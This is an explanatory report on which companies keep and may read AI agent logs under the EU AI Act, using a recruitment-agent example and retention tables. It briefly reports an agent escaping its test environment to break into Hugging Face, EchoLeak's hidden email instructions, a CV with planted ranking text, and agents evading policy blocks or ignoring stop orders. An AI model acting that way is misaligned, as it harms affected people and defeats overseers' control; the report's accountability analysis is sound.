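# Who Must Keep an AI Agent's Logs, and Who May Read Them: Dividing the Duties among Model Providers, Deployers and Auditors

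## The parties, the records and why the duties are split

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as a browser, a database or a payment service. Its activity log is the time-stamped record of its inputs, outputs, reasoning text, tool calls and tool results. Investigators, courts and the companies involved use these logs to establish what an agent did and who told it to. Several companies usually run an agent together, and each records the work that passes through its own systems, so one company rarely holds the whole log. Laws and contracts therefore have to specify who keeps each part, for how long, and who else may read it.

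Chains of this kind are common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all of them rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Some of the 30, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, come from the companies that train those models, so their chains have one fewer party. The index leaves out company-internal and single-purpose agents, so it is only indirect evidence about, for example, a specialised recruitment tool.

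### The companies, and the trouble with the word "provider"

The model provider develops the model and usually runs it on its own servers or a cloud partner's. The system provider writes the software around the model and places the finished agent on the market under its own name. This software, called scaffolding, assembles the prompts, passes the model's requests to tools and feeds the results back. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its work under its own authority. A tool vendor operates an outside service that the agent calls, such as a calendar or a payment gateway. Auditors and authorities are outside this supply chain. An auditor examines a company's records against stated criteria and reports a finding. In the European Union, national market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act (the Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence) for AI systems, while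 the AI Office, a body of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and some systems built on them.

The Act uses "provider" for both the company behind a model and the company behind an agent, although their duties differ. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page covers anyone who develops "an AI system or a general-purpose AI model" and places it on the market. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a company builds an agent on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the agent separately. Chapter V covers the model and binds the model provider. Chapter III covers the agent if it is a high-risk AI system, meaning one that falls under the Act's listed uses or regulated products, and binds the system provider and, separately, the deployer. The Commission takes a similar view in *How are AI agents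 addressed within the AI Act?*, but calls its thinking on agents preliminary. One company can hold more than one role. OpenAI is both model provider and system provider for ChatGPT Agent, and a bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both system provider and deployer.

"Deployer" also needs care, because researchers do not always use it as the Act does. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for agent logging, uses the word for the company that operates an AI system and serves it to users. Its statement that the deployer generally has access to all of an agent's outputs is true of whichever company runs the software, which for a hosted product is the system provider. An organisation that rents the same agent as a web service is a deployer under the Act, but it may see little more than the final answer.

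### One request and the records it leaves

A hypothetical employer uses a recruitment agent, a type of system that Nannini and colleagues class as high-risk. The system provider hosts the agent's software and buys access to a model from a model provider. A fourth company owns the calendar service the agent uses. A recruiter asks the agent to invite the strongest of five applicants to an interview on Thursday.

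| Step | What happens | Where a record arises |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The recruiter types the request into the employer's messaging system, which forwards it to the agent. | The employer's messaging system stores the text, the time and the recruiter's name. |
| Model call | The agent's software combines its standing instructions, the request and the five CVs into a prompt and sends it to the model. | The model provider logs the prompt, the model's output, the time and the account behind the call. |
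| Tool call | The model's output names one applicant and contains a request for a calendar entry. The agent's software checks the request and sends it on. | The system provider logs the check and the request as sent. |
| Result | The calendar service creates the entry, emails the applicant and returns a confirmation. | The tool vendor logs the call, the entry and the email. |
| Answer | The agent's software passes the confirmation to the model, which drafts a reply to the recruiter. | The model provider logs this second call, and the employer's messaging system stores the reply. |

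The system provider can see the most here, because its software handles every step and could log them all. If the employer ran the same software on its own servers, the employer would see the most instead.

The model provider sees much less. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that receives the input and output of each call and ties them to an account, but observes neither the agent's outside actions nor any processing on the customer's side. In the recruitment case, its log contains the request for a calendar entry, because the model wrote it, and later whatever version of the confirmation the software passed back. The log does not show whether the software sent, altered or blocked the request. The account in the log also belongs to the system provider, so a search there would identify the maker of the agent but not the employer.

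Chan and colleagues note that a tool vendor knows only the outputs that concern its own service. The calendar company has no record of the four applicants who received no invitation, but its log is still the best evidence that the invitation was sent. This is why AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* recommends recording both what the agent requested and what happened, along with the model and policy version active at the time. Auditors and authorities start with none of these records. The rejected applicants have none either, and the Austrian regulator RTR points out that users and affected persons are not among the actors to whom the Act gives roles.

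Even all five records together may not show who authorised an action, which is often the fact that matters most in a dispute. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes a tool history that shows a sent message but not the user request that authorised the recipient, or the company policy that allowed the message. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), this gap arises because the grounds for an action are in prompts and reasoning text that the software discards when the task ends, while execution logs record the action's effects. In the recruitment case, the employer would need its own personnel files to show that the recruiter had the right to fill the post.

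A 2026 incident shows how splitting the records can delay an investigation. An agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct it from its own systems, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in its evaluation. No one knew whose agent it was until the two investigations were connected, because nothing in the attack traffic offered a standard way to identify OpenAI. The researchers concede that ordinary investigation, with platform records and legal process, is good enough for individual cases. But they object that it is slow, and that agents may produce incidents faster than investigators can join the records. They propose planting distinctive text where the agent will read it and asking the model provider to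 search for it, which works only if the provider still has the log.

### Why no single company carries every duty

A legislator could make one company responsible for the whole log. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues against placing the full burden on any one party, because no actor in the supply chain has a complete picture and the chosen company would be liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. A model provider would be in this position if it had to prove that the calendar entry existed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which software providers push risk management onto end users who lack the practical means to do it. An employer required to keep reasoning text that it never receives would be in the same position as those users.

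In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Robin Staes-Polet of the non-profit The Future Society says that model providers bear a particular responsibility because of their resources and expertise. That is a good reason to ask them to do more to assess risks, but a weaker reason to make them the main keepers of logs, since expertise does not let a provider see what the agent's software did between two model calls.

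Splitting the duties creates its own problems. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that modular supply chains can obscure responsibility and that failures emerge at the boundaries between organisations. If the system provider and the calendar company use unrelated identifiers for the same call, an investigator with both records may be unable to match them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that agent developers build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning traces, and that deployers configure it for their setting and protect the logs against tampering. Where several agents work together, it proposes that whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates them, keep the trails coherent across organisations. This guidance is sensible, but it assumes that the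 agents share an orchestration layer with a single operator, which two companies whose agents deal with each other directly may not have.

### Generating, keeping, reading and handing over

Discussions of agent logs often run together four questions that have different answers and can fall on different companies.

Whether a system can generate logs depends on its design. The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". In the recruitment case, this requirement applies to the system provider, who writes the software. A product can meet such a requirement and still leave no usable record a year later, because a system's ability to record events does not oblige anyone to store the logs.

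Who must keep a log depends on who controls it. System providers (activeMind.legal's *Article 19*) and deployers (the European Commission's *Article 26* page) must each keep automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 3 of the Act, in the version of May 2026, does not define control. A workable reading is that control means the practical and legal ability to store, retrieve and delete the log. An employer that can view recent runs on the system provider's dashboard, but cannot export them or stop their deletion, has access to the log but does not control it.

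The retention period is how long a company must or may keep a log, so it can have a minimum and a maximum. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers and deployers store complete logs for an initial period by default and extend that period when an incident needs further study. They also propose keeping logs longer when an agent helps with financial decisions or has access to users' accounts.

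Permission to read a log is separate from storing it. A system provider may hold the recruitment log on its servers under a contract that forbids its staff to open it. Access can also be partial. Chan and colleagues distinguish the level of detail a reader gets (summary statistics, records without names, or identifiable records) from the quantity, which can range from all entries to a few released for a compelling reason.

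Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, system providers must give an authority access to the logs under their control if it makes a reasoned request, meaning one that states its grounds. Deployers have a more general duty to cooperate. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) identifies a limit in the rule for system providers, who choose how detailed the record is. An authority that wanted to know why the agent preferred one applicant could receive every log entry the rule covers and still find only start times and tool names. According to the Commission, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. None of these four provisions is addressed to the model provider as such, although its servers hold the prompt and the output.

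### Interests that conflict

Deployers want detailed evidence of what their agents did. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident logs, describes a coding agent that deletes a company's production database. The company then has to establish which tool call ran, which safeguard evaluated it and whether a human approved it. A deployer that expects such questions has good reason to keep as many records as it can and to store them where it can easily get to them.

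Model providers have mixed incentives to keep and disclose logs. Stored inputs and outputs help them find customers who misuse their models, and Chocron and colleagues note that a provider could then warn the operator, restrict the account or close it. Providers have less incentive to disclose what they hold. Ezell and colleagues count the documentation of proprietary models among the sensitive material in an investigation, and observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. Business customers want providers to store less, to protect the customers' own secrets. Chan and colleagues report that by 2024 some cloud providers offered terms without logging, subject to real-time monitoring for abuse. Such monitoring can stop a forbidden action as it happens, but it leaves an investigator nothing to examine if the problem is discovered later.

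Users and third parties have an interest in smaller logs. Chan and colleagues argue that if agents take over a wide range of human activities, information about an agent may amount to information about the person it serves. The recruitment log contains five people's CVs and reveals a good deal about how one recruiter works. *When Agents Act Unwatched* therefore rejects retaining everything and asks for limits on what logs may be used for, access by role, and a way to extract the minimum evidence that a dispute requires. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacting the logs in incident reports and reserving fuller versions for investigators. This does more to limit what people can read than what is kept, since the complete log still exists and someone has to guard it.

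Finally, outsiders have reason to distrust a log kept by the party under scrutiny. In 2025 researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a malicious email with hidden instructions to extract confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues found that the public advisories omitted the information needed to pinpoint how and why the agent complied. Detailed logs, reasoning traces and the history of changes to Copilot's defences would have helped, but Microsoft, whose defences failed, holds most of that material. Two organisations may also distrust each other's logs. *Agent Flight Recorder* considers a dispute over whether one organisation's agent had authority to delegate a harmful task to another's, and concludes that a neutral party must be able to verify the record without trusting either operator. Access to both organisations' logs is not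 enough if either could have edited its copy beforehand, so there is a case for placing the log, or a fingerprint of it, with a third party before any dispute begins.

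## Finding out which party holds each record

Before anyone can assign a log to a keeper or place a copy with a third party, they need an inventory of which records exist, who holds each one and when that holder will delete it. Much of this information is in the model and cloud companies' documentation. Some of the terms in it changed within a few months in 2026, so an inventory should include the date someone last checked it.

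### What each record can show about a failure

Ezell and colleagues offer a good starting list, which matches each type of record to the causes of an incident it can reveal. They sort these causes into system factors (the developer's choices in training and design), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered) and cognitive errors (where the agent overlooked, misread or misjudged something, or carried out an action badly). The table below condenses their list and adds invented examples from the recruitment agent, which had to invite the strongest of five applicants to an interview.

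| Record | Causes it can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | System | The instructions favoured applicants who could start at once. |
| User prompts | Contextual | The recruiter wrote "Thursday" without a date. |
| External information | Contextual | One CV contained hidden text telling the agent to rank it first. |
| Scaffolding logs | System | A filter cut off the last page of a CV before the model received it. |
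| Reasoning traces | System, contextual and cognitive | The text mixes up two applicants. |
| Responses and actions | System, contextual and cognitive | The agent requested an invitation for the wrong person. |
| Metadata, such as times and session identifiers | System, contextual and cognitive | The request went out before the recruiter had finished typing a correction. |
| Documentation and change logs | System | The system provider had altered the CV filter a week earlier. |
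| Configuration, such as model version and random seed | System, contextual and cognitive, mainly by allowing a re-run | An investigator repeats the request on the same model version. |
| Tool details and tool state | Contextual | The calendar already had an entry at that hour. |

Reasoning traces can point to any of these causes. But Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match the reasoning behind its output, so the traces still need checking against the agent's actions.

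Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it, along with any errors and how the agent obtained access. These details are easy to lose because activity logs do not always contain them. For example, a browsing agent's log consists of snapshots of pages and may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

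A record can also omit so much that it is of little use. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data that came back. An auditor would know that the agent did something but could not reconstruct what. The paper also finds that current tools rarely record retries, fallbacks and approvals as separate phases. In its example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the text, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy from the start or tried to get round it.

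Nian and colleagues conclude from this that if checking a policy requires a field that no relevant entry contains, the log cannot show whether the agent complied, however many entries it has. An employer that requires a recruiter to approve every invitation should therefore check that the log has an approval field. The inventory should list the fields in each log as well as the logs themselves.

### Who holds the records in five hosting arrangements

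Which party holds each record depends mainly on where the agent's software and the model run. Software usually reaches a model through an API, an interface that accepts requests from other programs. A deployer can instead run an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published for others to download.

| Arrangement | Who can log the agent's software and tool requests | Who may hold prompts and outputs |
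|---|---|---|
| Direct model API: the system provider's software calls the model provider's own service. | System provider | The system provider if it logs them, and the model provider for a limited time |
| Cloud marketplace: the same software rents the model through a cloud company. | System provider | The system provider if it logs them, and the cloud company or the model provider for a limited time |
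| Hosted agent: a vendor runs the whole product on its own servers. | Vendor | The vendor, which decides what the deployer can view or export |
| Agent on the deployer's own machines, calling a hosted model. | Deployer | The deployer if it logs them, and the model provider or cloud company for a limited time |
| Open weights: the deployer runs both the agent and the model. | Deployer | The deployer alone |

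One agent can involve two of these arrangements. The employer uses the recruitment agent as a hosted product, but the agent's vendor calls the model through a direct API, so the inventory has to cover both links. In every arrangement, the tool vendor also has its own record. According to OpenAI's API documentation, data sent to an outside tool server falls under that server's retention policy, so the model provider's terms don't cover how long the calendar company keeps its log.

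Cloud marketplaces need the closest checking because either the cloud company or the model provider may hold the data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists Anthropic as the data processor, the company that handles the data for the customer, for Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business). For Amazon Bedrock, AWS's own service for renting models, the processor is AWS. Google Cloud likewise offers one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages. If a purchasing record lists only "Claude, through AWS", an investigator could not tell from it which company to ask.

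A deployer has the most control when it uses an open-weights model, since it can log everything the model generates and keep the exact version for a re-run. But if the deployer does not keep logs, no model provider or cloud company will have a copy.

Reasoning text is the hardest record to trace to a holder in the arrangements that use a hosted model. The model provider's or cloud company's servers generate it, and the customer receives only what the API returns. Anthropic's retention terms list its thinking feature as eligible for zero data retention, but they do not specify whether customers receive the full reasoning or a shortened version. The inventory should include the provider's written answer on this point. Under zero data retention, any reasoning that the provider neither returned nor stored would be lost when the request ended.

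### What the companies store by default

The next table gives default terms for business customers. It draws on Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), OpenAI's API documentation, AWS's *Data retention* and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. "Flagged" means an automated classifier has marked the content as a possible breach of the usage rules.

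| Service | What the company stores | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API, most models | Prompts and outputs | Deletion within 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged |
| Anthropic API, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models | Prompts and outputs | 30 days; longer if flagged |
| OpenAI API, most functions | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or protection from harm requires it |
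| OpenAI Responses API | In addition, stored responses | At least 30 days |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 models | Prompts and outputs, inside AWS | Up to 30 days |
| Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI models other than the open-weight ones | Flagged traffic only | Up to 30 days |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.8 | No prompts or outputs | None |

Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation. Anthropic's terms still include those periods and also allow it to keep the classifier's scores for flagged chats for up to seven years. The main change came on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them.

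Most of these periods are maximums. "Within 30 days" and "up to 30 days" allow a company to delete a prompt on the first day, so a system provider cannot rely on the model provider still having a copy when it investigates. Even the full 30 days is far shorter than the AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems.

Anthropic's documentation is also inconsistent about its older models. Its privacy article describes deletion within 30 days. Its API page states that conversation content is "not retained by default" outside the Fable and Mythos models, but also calls 30-day retention the "standard" setting. Until Anthropic clears this up, customers with confidentiality duties should assume a copy exists for 30 days, and customers that may need evidence should not count on one.

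Records from hosted agents can last much longer than records from plain model calls. Claude Managed Agents, in which Anthropic runs the agent as well as the model, keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them. OpenAI's service for hosted agents also stores session data until it is deleted. A system provider that moves from its own software to one of these services therefore has to set a deletion date itself, whereas before it had to make sure that records were kept.

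An inventory of who holds each record can quickly go out of date. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use the model on Bedrock only if they let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days. AWS now calls that mode a legacy setting and does not share content with model providers. It stores the data itself and may review it. An investigator who relied on the June terms would send a request to Anthropic instead of AWS.

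AWS customers also have to check each region separately, because the retention setting applies only to the region where they set it. If they let AWS route requests across regions, the stored copy is in the region that processed the request. AWS warns that even if a customer tells one of its interfaces not to store responses, data from some models may still be kept at AWS for safety review, and the customer cannot retrieve it.

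Anthropic states that when Google manages the service on Google's cloud, any data kept for Anthropic's most capable models stays in Google's environment. It refers customers to Google's documentation for the rest. A forum reply on Microsoft Q&A (2025) said that Microsoft stores prompts sent to OpenAI's models within Azure for up to 30 days, and that OpenAI cannot access them. A forum reply from February 2025 is weak evidence of the current terms, so customers should ask Microsoft for them.

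### Logs for the customer's own use

The retention periods above mostly serve the companies' own checks for abuse. Deployers of hosted products depend on separate logging features, whose defaults vary. According to Microsoft, its audit system automatically records interactions with Copilot, its AI assistant, once an organisation has enabled auditing. For AI applications from other companies, Microsoft charges by use and keeps the audit logs for 180 days. Six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days, so a deployer that needs six months of logs would have to export them before they expire.

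An owner can export an organisation's ordinary audit log from Anthropic for the past 180 days, but it leaves out the titles and contents of chats. A deployer could use the log to show that a conversation took place, but would need a separate data export to read what was said. Anthropic also offers a live feed from Cowork, its agent for office work, which covers tool calls, file access and human approvals, but it sends nothing until an administrator sets up a destination. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers can obtain workspace logs and metadata through a compliance service.

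### Zero data retention and the case for complete logs

Zero data retention removes the model provider's copy. Under Anthropic's version, the company does not store prompts or responses after returning the answer. OpenAI's version keeps customer content out of the abuse-monitoring logs and turns off response storage, even if the customer's software requests it. Neither version affects what the customer or a tool vendor records.

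Even under zero data retention, Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, and both companies keep data when the law requires it. The arrangement also excludes some features. Anthropic stores data from its code execution tool for up to 30 days and data from batch jobs for 29 days, and customers with zero data retention can still use these features. A developer who adds code execution to an agent may therefore have data stored for up to 30 days without seeing an error message.

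Anthropic and OpenAI agree that safety checks sometimes need to compare many requests. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. OpenAI adds the case of an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. The companies differ on who should hold the text of the requests until they can be compared. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) draws the same contrast.

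Anthropic requires 30 days of storage for its most capable models, either on its own servers or with the cloud company. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced Private Safety Processing, which keeps the content on infrastructure that the customer controls. Automated checks run there across related requests, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. The customer can investigate with its own records and choose whether to share them. This preserves a log, but the customer holds the evidence even when it is the party under suspicion.

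Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep complete logs for an initial period that can be extended. These logs would cover the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, with times, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data and the identity of each component. They accept that storage costs and privacy limit the length of this period. They do not set a number of days, but they cite Anthropic's 30-day default as an example of the practice they mean.

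Extending the retention period works only if someone notices the incident before the first deletion. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. It adds that some failures come to light only when the people affected report them. A rejected applicant may complain in the third month, after a 30-day log has been deleted. A deployer should therefore base the initial period on how long complaints usually take to arrive, rather than on the model provider's default.

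Ezell and colleagues concede that a fuller investigation may be impossible under zero data retention. They suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least make some incidents, such as misuse, rarer. That is a reasonable hope for misuse, since a provider can refuse customers it does not trust, but screening does little to prevent honest mistakes. A respectable employer would pass the screening, and its agent could still invite the wrong applicant. The exception for flagged content has the same limit, because a classifier built to detect harmful requests would not normally flag an ordinary calendar entry. A customer that asks for zero data retention should first make sure that its own logging works, because it may become the only holder of the prompts and outputs.

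### Actions missing from the customer's log

Two documented cases show that a customer's own log can also be incomplete. In July 2025, a researcher at the security training company Pistachio was testing one of its products, which relied on the customer's audit log, when he noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording the access there. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that a user could cause this deliberately with a simple request, and that it could also happen by chance. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files through Copilot without the access appearing in the log.

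*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) starts from the researcher's article and places the gap in the contents of audit events for files in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's document storage service. Nian and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a log records an action but lacks the detail an auditor needs.

By Pistachio's account, another researcher had reported the same fault a year earlier. Microsoft rated it "important", scheduled the full fix for 17 August 2025 and told the researcher that it did not plan to notify customers. This is one side's version of the exchange, from someone who strongly disagreed with the decision. If it is accurate, organisations that used Copilot before the fix may have incomplete logs that Microsoft never told them about. Fixing the logging code does not restore the missing entries, so investigators looking into that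 period should not treat the absence of an entry as proof that Copilot did not access a file.

In March 2026, while Cowork was still a research preview, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026) warned that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which organisations use to retrieve records of their staff's use of Claude. The conversation history was stored on each user's computer, where administrators could not manage or export it. Anthropic advised organisations that needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work. But Cowork was on by default, so an organisation that missed the warning would have had an agent running without a central log. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* gives the missing audit log as the most critical reason for keeping the product disabled.

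Anthropic has since closed most of this gap. Its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced that Enterprise customers could retrieve transcripts, each tied to a verified user, with prompts, responses and tool activity. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026), a vendor's blog post, dates the new functions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to 11 August 2026. For Cowork sessions from before the change, the only transcript may still be on the user's computer, and it would be gone if that computer were lost or wiped.

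The new coverage creates a second copy, with different rules. Anthropic keeps transcripts of sessions run on users' computers for six years unless the organisation has set a shorter period. Administrators can retrieve these transcripts but cannot yet delete them through the same interface. They also cannot centrally delete the history on the computers. By the definition used earlier, a deployer in this position has access to the log without full control over it.

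The announcement still excludes sessions that run through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. An employer that switches Cowork from Anthropic's own service to one of these clouds would lose the central transcript, even though its staff keep using the same product.

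## Assigning the duty to keep logs under the EU AI Act

An inventory shows which company holds each record, but the AI Act doesn't require every holder to keep its records. A holder's duty depends on whether the agent is high-risk, who its system provider is, whether another company has taken over that role, and who controls the logs. The logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, so high-risk status comes first. In July 2026, a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI amended several of the relevant provisions and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Act with the changes marked.

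### Whether the agent is high-risk

The Act's logging duties for AI systems are in Articles 12, 19 and 26(6), and they cover only high-risk systems. A coding agent with write access to a company's customer database would usually fall outside that class, so these articles would not require logs for it, despite the damage it could do.

A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. A system can also be high-risk if it serves a use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, education or, as with the recruitment agent, hiring. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems, but never those that profile people, and an agent that picks the strongest of five applicants from their CVs is almost certainly profiling them.

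General-purpose agents are harder to classify because they are sold for many kinds of work. Classification depends on the intended purpose, which is the use that the system provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's other material promotes the excluded use. For example, a company whose terms forbid hiring decisions but whose website shows the agent sorting CVs would be the provider of a high-risk system and would have the logging duties that follow.

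The system provider makes this assessment itself, under the supervision of the market surveillance authority. Pinsent Masons points out in a commentary on the draft that the result can affect other companies in the chain, including those that later modify or rebrand the system. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not bind the Court of Justice, but vendors have no better indication of how the authorities will approach a general-purpose agent.

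The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions (Article 2(8)). The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face was being tested, so Articles 12 and 19 would probably not have required OpenAI to keep the agent's logs, even if they had been in force and the agent had been of a high-risk type.

### Who the system provider is, and when the role moves

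In the recruitment case, the system provider is the agent's vendor. A company that builds a high-risk agent only for its own use also has the provider's duties, because the Act's definition of a provider includes companies that put their own systems into service.

Under Article 25(1), a deployer, reseller or other company takes over the provider's duties, including the duty to keep logs, in any of these situations:

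- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

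For rebranding, the Act allows for a contract to allocate the obligations differently. A reseller that puts its logo on the recruitment agent could agree with the original vendor that the vendor will continue to keep the logs. The Act does not mention such contracts for the other two situations.

Deployers of general-purpose agents are most likely to become providers through a change of purpose. Suppose an employer buys an office agent whose maker clearly excludes hiring in all its material, then uses the agent to rank job applicants. If this counts as changing the intended purpose, the employer becomes the system's provider and must ensure that software it did not write can record the events that Article 12 requires.

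Article 25(2) would normally require the original maker to cooperate with the new provider, and the Omnibus added that this includes providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. But the maker does not have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The employer might then have no technical means of fulfilling its own duty, so it would be safer not to use the agent for hiring unless the maker agrees in writing to supply the logs. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify whether an instruction to rank applicants is enough to change a system's purpose.

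A change of provider can also leave no one responsible for keeping old logs. Under Article 25(2), the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that particular system once another company takes over. The article does not specify whether the original provider must continue to store logs from before the change, and the Omnibus's list of assistance does not mention those logs. A company that plans to modify a high-risk agent should therefore obtain the existing logs first.

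### What the provider and the deployer must do

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | System provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 13(3)(f) | System provider | Where relevant, describe in the instructions how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs |
| Article 19 | System provider | Keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months |
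| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months |

Article 12 defines the necessary records by their purpose. The system must be able to record events that help identify when it may present a risk or when someone has substantially modified it. For example, if the recruitment agent began to prefer a different kind of applicant after a change of model, the log should help reveal it. The system must also record events relevant to post-market monitoring, the provider's own review of how its product performs in use, such as repeated failures to create calendar entries. Finally, the log must support the deployer's monitoring under Article 26(5), for example by showing whether an invitation went out without a recruiter's approval.

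Article 13 requires the provider to describe whatever log collection features the system has, but it does not give the deployer a right to a copy of the log. A provider that stores everything itself could also cite the words "where relevant" to argue that it has nothing to describe. But if the provider's instructions tell deployers to switch on logging or export the log each month, Article 26(1) obliges them to do so. This matters because Article 26(6) covers only logs that the system has generated, so it would not by itself stop a deployer from leaving logging off.

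The logs must be kept for at least six months and for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose. If rejected applicants have more than six months to bring a claim, an employer would therefore have good reason to keep the recruitment log longer. Neither article specifies when the period begins. The most natural reading is that it runs from when each entry is created, since a single starting date for the whole log would mean later entries were kept for less time than earlier ones.

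The Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for much longer, until ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. An authority that examines the recruitment agent in its third year could therefore learn how it was designed to log events, but find no log of the disputed decision.

Articles 19 and 26(6) both allow other laws, in particular data protection law, to override the six-month minimum. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, an article on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, treats six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules. A deployer should therefore start from six months and check whether other laws change that period before setting an automatic deletion date.

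Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. Read literally, this rule covers every use of AI by the institution, so a bank that uses the recruitment agent would have to keep its hiring logs with its financial services records. The rule does not repeat the control limit or the six-month minimum. A bank could argue that the control limit still applies because it appears in the general duty just before, but the Act does not settle the point.

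Deployers also need proof that they kept the logs. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* lists proof of monitoring and log retention among the evidence that smaller companies are likely to lack. For the recruitment agent, this proof could be a dated copy of the retention setting and the result of a test retrieval of logs from five months earlier.

### Who controls the log

Both retention duties cover only logs under the company's control, so a company can be the provider or deployer of a high-risk agent and still have no log to keep. The Omnibus did not add a definition of control. The IAPP article and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, repeat the Act's phrase without explaining it. The working definition used so far, the practical and legal ability to store, retrieve and delete a log, gives these results for the recruitment agent:

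| Who controls the log | Example | Who must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties | The vendor hosts the agent and sends a copy of every entry to the employer's archive. | The vendor and the employer, each for its own copy |
| Only the system provider | The employer can view recent runs on a dashboard but cannot export them or stop their deletion. | The vendor |
| Only the deployer | The employer runs the agent's software on its own servers, to which the vendor has no access. | The employer |
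| Neither | The model provider stores reasoning text that it never sends to the vendor or the employer. | Nobody under Articles 19 and 26(6) |

The Act is fairly clear about the first three cases. If both parties control a copy, both have a duty to keep it, and neither article lets one party rely on the other. They can agree by contract that the vendor will run the archive, but an employer that gives up its own copy should check whether it still controls one at the vendor. If only the employer controls the log, the vendor has no duty to keep it under Article 19, but must still have built software that can produce the log and, where relevant, explained how to store it.

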